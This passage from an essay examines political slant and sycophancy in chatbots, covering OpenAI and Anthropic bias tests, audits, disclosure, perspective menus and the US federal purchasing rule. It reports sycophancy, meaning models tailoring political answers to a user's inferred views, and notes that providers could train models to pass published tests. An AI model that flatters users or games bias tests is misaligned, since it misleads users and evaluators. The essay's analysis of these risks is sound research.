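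Even-handed answers should reduce shopping among people who want to understand an issue, but could increase it among those who want someone to decide for them. Two in five of the Americans who used chatbots for election information wanted help choosing a candidate. If a chatbot gives these users a balanced account of both candidates, they may switch to one that will recommend a candidate.

### How providers test for even-handedness

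OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias and publish some of the results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the role of the border, while the most conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

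GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side of a question that has several;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The second is a form of sycophancy, and the third and fourth are mostly slant. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal wording pulled the answers further from neutrality than charged conservative wording did.

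OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it understates the rate among political ones. If one response in twenty concerned politics, the low end of the range Nagler found, up to 0.2% of political responses could be biased, which would still be very few. But OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the model answers and the grading instructions, and used its own model as the grader. The test also left out web search, which may be the source of much of Grok's lean.

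Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political positions, and checks whether the model treats them alike. It also counts refusals and acknowledgments of the other side. Fortune (2025) lists even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's own model didn't score highest, which is mildly reassuring about the test's fairness.

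The scores depend partly on the grader. For *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts that Claude had graded. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely remarked that the issue was complex, or when one side got a better-argued answer. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. The two graders weighted the requirements for an even-handed answer differently, and neither was malfunctioning.

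A chatbot can also treat both sides alike and still be sycophantic. One that wrote a glowing defense of rent caps for tenants and an equally glowing attack on them for landlords would have an $s$ of zero and a very large $k$ in the formula. The separate count of how often a model acknowledges opposing views is a better guide to whether it resists sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges them substantially more often in political discussions than Opus 4.7 did.

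A high score doesn't guarantee balanced verdicts either. Grok 4 scored 96%, but a later version, Grok 4.7, recommended Republicans in most of the races that Convovo tested. These results come from different versions and different tasks, but a model can argue both sides equally well and still pick the same side whenever someone makes it choose.

### Fixing several chatbots at once

Shoppers benefit much more from a fix when other providers make the same one. The opening example can be extended from one fixed chatbot to four:

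| Chatbots that agree only 10% of the time | How often a shopper finds agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 89% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 64% |
| All four | 34% |

Fixing the fourth model removes about as much agreement as fixing the first three combined. So a voluntary standard that one large provider ignores would help shoppers much less than you would expect from its number of members. The provider that stays out may also attract the users who most want agreement.

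Fixing every model is probably impossible. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, points out that fairly cheap retraining can push a model to the left, the center or the right, and he includes two such models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, in his tests. Anyone can retrain an open model and sell it as a partisan chatbot. Still, most people use a handful of large products, and finding an obscure chatbot takes more effort than opening another familiar app.

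Shared tests are the easiest measure to start with. Anthropic has published its test so that others can run it. If every provider reported results on the same questions, users and journalists could compare providers, and a provider could see whether a competitor was winning customers through flattery. But companies could train their models to do well on published questions without changing much else, so the test would need some questions that providers don't see in advance. To detect sycophancy, it would also need pairs of users with opposing views.

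Independent audits address the conflict of interest. Rozado thinks it is unwise to leave the job entirely to developers and proposes organizations that would continuously monitor models for political bias. The Washington Post, Convovo and Voting Monitor already do parts of this. Their main difficulty is access, because tests through the developer interface can miss an app's refusals and instructions, and can't show how memory changes an answer for a particular person. The Algorithms+Elections Project solved the second problem by running questions in volunteers' own accounts, which is slower and more expensive.

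Audits that use human judges are also costly. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as the one he ran with Westwood and Grimmer are too expensive to repeat regularly. Companies could instead survey small groups and train a model to predict how people would rate an answer, but Hall said in 2025 that such predictions weren't yet accurate.

Sharing users' ratings between companies would do more than sharing tests, because pooled feedback kept Törnberg and colleagues' models from diverging. But it would require competitors to exchange commercially valuable data.

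### Telling users about slant

Rozado also wants providers to disclose their models' political preferences, for example by publishing a measure of each model's slant along with information about its training data and feedback. Regulators could then act against companies that market a slanted chatbot as impartial.

Disclosing each chatbot's slant could make shopping easier, because a conservative could go straight to the one most likely to agree. Disclosure would at least save people from relying on branding, which misled anyone who expected conservative answers from Truth Search. But its effect may be limited, since the warning-label experiment suggests that people can know about a chatbot's bias and still be influenced by it.

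A measure of sycophancy might be more useful than a measure of slant. Users who know that a chatbot leans left can allow for it or compare it with one that leans right. If they learn that a chatbot gave landlords and tenants opposite answers, they would know that its agreement means little, whichever side they are on. This would help someone shopping for agreement only by showing which chatbot is the most sycophantic.

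### Letting users choose the slant

Hall would go further and let users choose a slant openly. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he argues that a chatbot shouldn't quietly infer a user's politics and adapt its answers to match. His prototype first gives a neutral answer to a political question, then lets the user pick another from a menu of ideological perspectives, such as libertarian or MAGA. Gemini generates each perspective from different instructions.

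Hall sketches three ways an ordinary chatbot could offer political perspectives. It could add an invitation to see a partisan analysis below its answer, though users might ignore it. It could show answers from different sides next to each other, which makes the disagreement hard to miss but gives people more to read. Or it could ask users to choose a perspective from a marketplace before they start, which would be a nuisance because most conversations aren't about politics. Political groups could write the perspectives themselves, so companies wouldn't risk caricaturing their views.

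The menu would let users shop for agreement within a single chatbot. The tenant could get an agreeing answer without opening Grok, so the menu wouldn't reduce how much agreement people find. Its advantage is that the tenant would see a neutral answer first and know that the next one is partisan because they asked for it. The provider would also keep the customer, which gives it a commercial reason to offer the menu. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which sells AI products, but his proposal would limit the hidden personalization that such companies might prefer.

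In their review *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose that a chatbot have a few characters, such as a skeptic, an optimist and a fact checker, answer the same question in parallel. Conflicting answers give users something to compare, whereas a single polished answer invites them to stop thinking. They note that role-playing games in which a player controls a group typically have three to five active voices, but they leave open how many would be best for a chatbot.

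Having one model answer as several characters could help with shopping because users would see the unwelcome answers along with the welcome one. In the earlier example about rent caps and building, someone who read all four chatbots' answers did much better than someone who stopped at the first one that agreed. But those four chatbots were independent. Characters that run on one model share its knowledge and most of its mistakes, so agreement among four of them may be little better evidence than one character's answer.

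Ghosh and colleagues identify other risks. A company could stage a debate that always leads to the same conclusion. In a study they cite, several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so a biased panel could be worse than a biased chatbot. Users who can pick the characters may choose only voices they find comfortable, but otherwise someone else has to decide which views to include. People might also learn to ignore a character who always disagrees. Researchers have tested few of these designs on real users over time. One worrying finding is that people who saw previews of ChatGPT's arguments chose more arguments from their own side.

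### The federal purchasing rule

The US government has tried to influence several providers at once through what it buys. In its guidance, the Trump administration tells suppliers of language models not to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their outputs. As Hall points out, the guidance exempts judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Rozado had proposed using government purchasing standards this way in January 2025.

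The rule suits slant better than sycophancy. A model designed to lean left for everyone would break it, but one that starts out neutral and agrees with whatever politics a user reveals might not, because the user prompted the judgment. Hall worries that companies will respond by inferring people's politics from their history and tailoring answers without telling them. In the toy formula, the rule would push $s$ towards zero but leave providers free to raise $k$.

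The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, because slant that comes from training data or from the ratings of a one-sided audience may be unintentional. The rule also concerns models for government use, so a provider could sell federal agencies a neutral version and leave its public chatbot unchanged. But the provider might not want to maintain two versions, in which case the rule would affect ordinary users indirectly.

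### Who decides what is neutral

Every measure that aims at neutrality needs a definition of it, and existing definitions give different results. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Three rankings from 2025 show how much the choice of definition matters.

| Measure | Google | xAI | OpenAI |
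|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's combined ranking of 20 models, least biased first | 19th and 20th (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash) | 2nd (Grok Beta) | 17th (GPT-4o) |
| Americans' ratings of eight companies' models | Least slanted | Second most slanted | Most slanted |
| Anthropic's even-handedness score | 97% | 96% | 89% |

The rankings cover different model versions, and a small open model from Google came first in Rozado's list, so some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. But the methods also measure different things. Rozado combined four measures, including how closely a model's wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. The American raters judged whole answers, and Anthropic compared how models treated opposing requests. A regulator's choice of method would therefore determine which company looked biased.

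Rozado recommends that AI stick to facts and avoid taking sides on lawful questions of value that divide people along party lines, such as whether a city should cap rents. But this makes neutrality depend on what the parties currently disagree about, so a model might have to stop defending a principle once one party abandoned it. The rule also works poorly across countries, because a question that divides Americans may be settled in Germany. Hall told Harrison that neutrality can reinforce the status quo and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh users' perception of slant.

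Government involvement adds a more specific danger, because an administration that buys a lot of AI could treat its own views as neutral and its critics' views as ideology. The next administration could reverse those labels, and companies that wanted contracts would have a reason to follow each in turn. Independent auditors with published methods can also be biased, but users can ignore them or consult several.

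### Diversity and the right to choose

If all providers gave the same balanced answer, people could no longer check one chatbot against another. Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader learns more from two newspapers than from one only if the two omit different facts. Rozado argues that chatbots with the same slant could narrow the range of opinions in society, or divide people into those who trust AI and those who see it as manipulation. He also warns that chatbots with different slants could deepen polarization by attracting people who already share their views.

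A shared standard against sycophancy would reduce diversity among chatbots less than a shared standard of neutrality. Providers could agree that a chatbot's judgment of rent control shouldn't depend on whether a tenant or a landlord is asking, and still disagree about rent control. In the formula, they would all lower $k$ and keep their own $s$. Users could still shop around, and might do so more, but the agreement they found would come from a chatbot that tells everyone the same thing. This standard is also easier to check, since a tester can ask the same question while posing as two different people and compare the answers, without deciding what the neutral answer is.

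The remaining objection is that adults are entitled to a source they agree with, just as they are free to read a partisan newspaper. Many #keep4o posts made a similar argument about models. Lai found language about rights in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of the others. Hall bases his menu on the American free-speech tradition, in which citizens hear rival claims and decide among them.

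The argument that users have a right to choose their chatbot supports an open choice of slant much better than it supports hidden sycophancy. Readers of a partisan newspaper know its slant and can see that other people buy different papers. By contrast, a tenant whose chatbot agrees with them because it remembers that they rent hasn't chosen a slant. The right to choose also carries less weight when someone else bears the consequences, as when a user in a dispute with their brother finds a chatbot that says they don't need to apologize.
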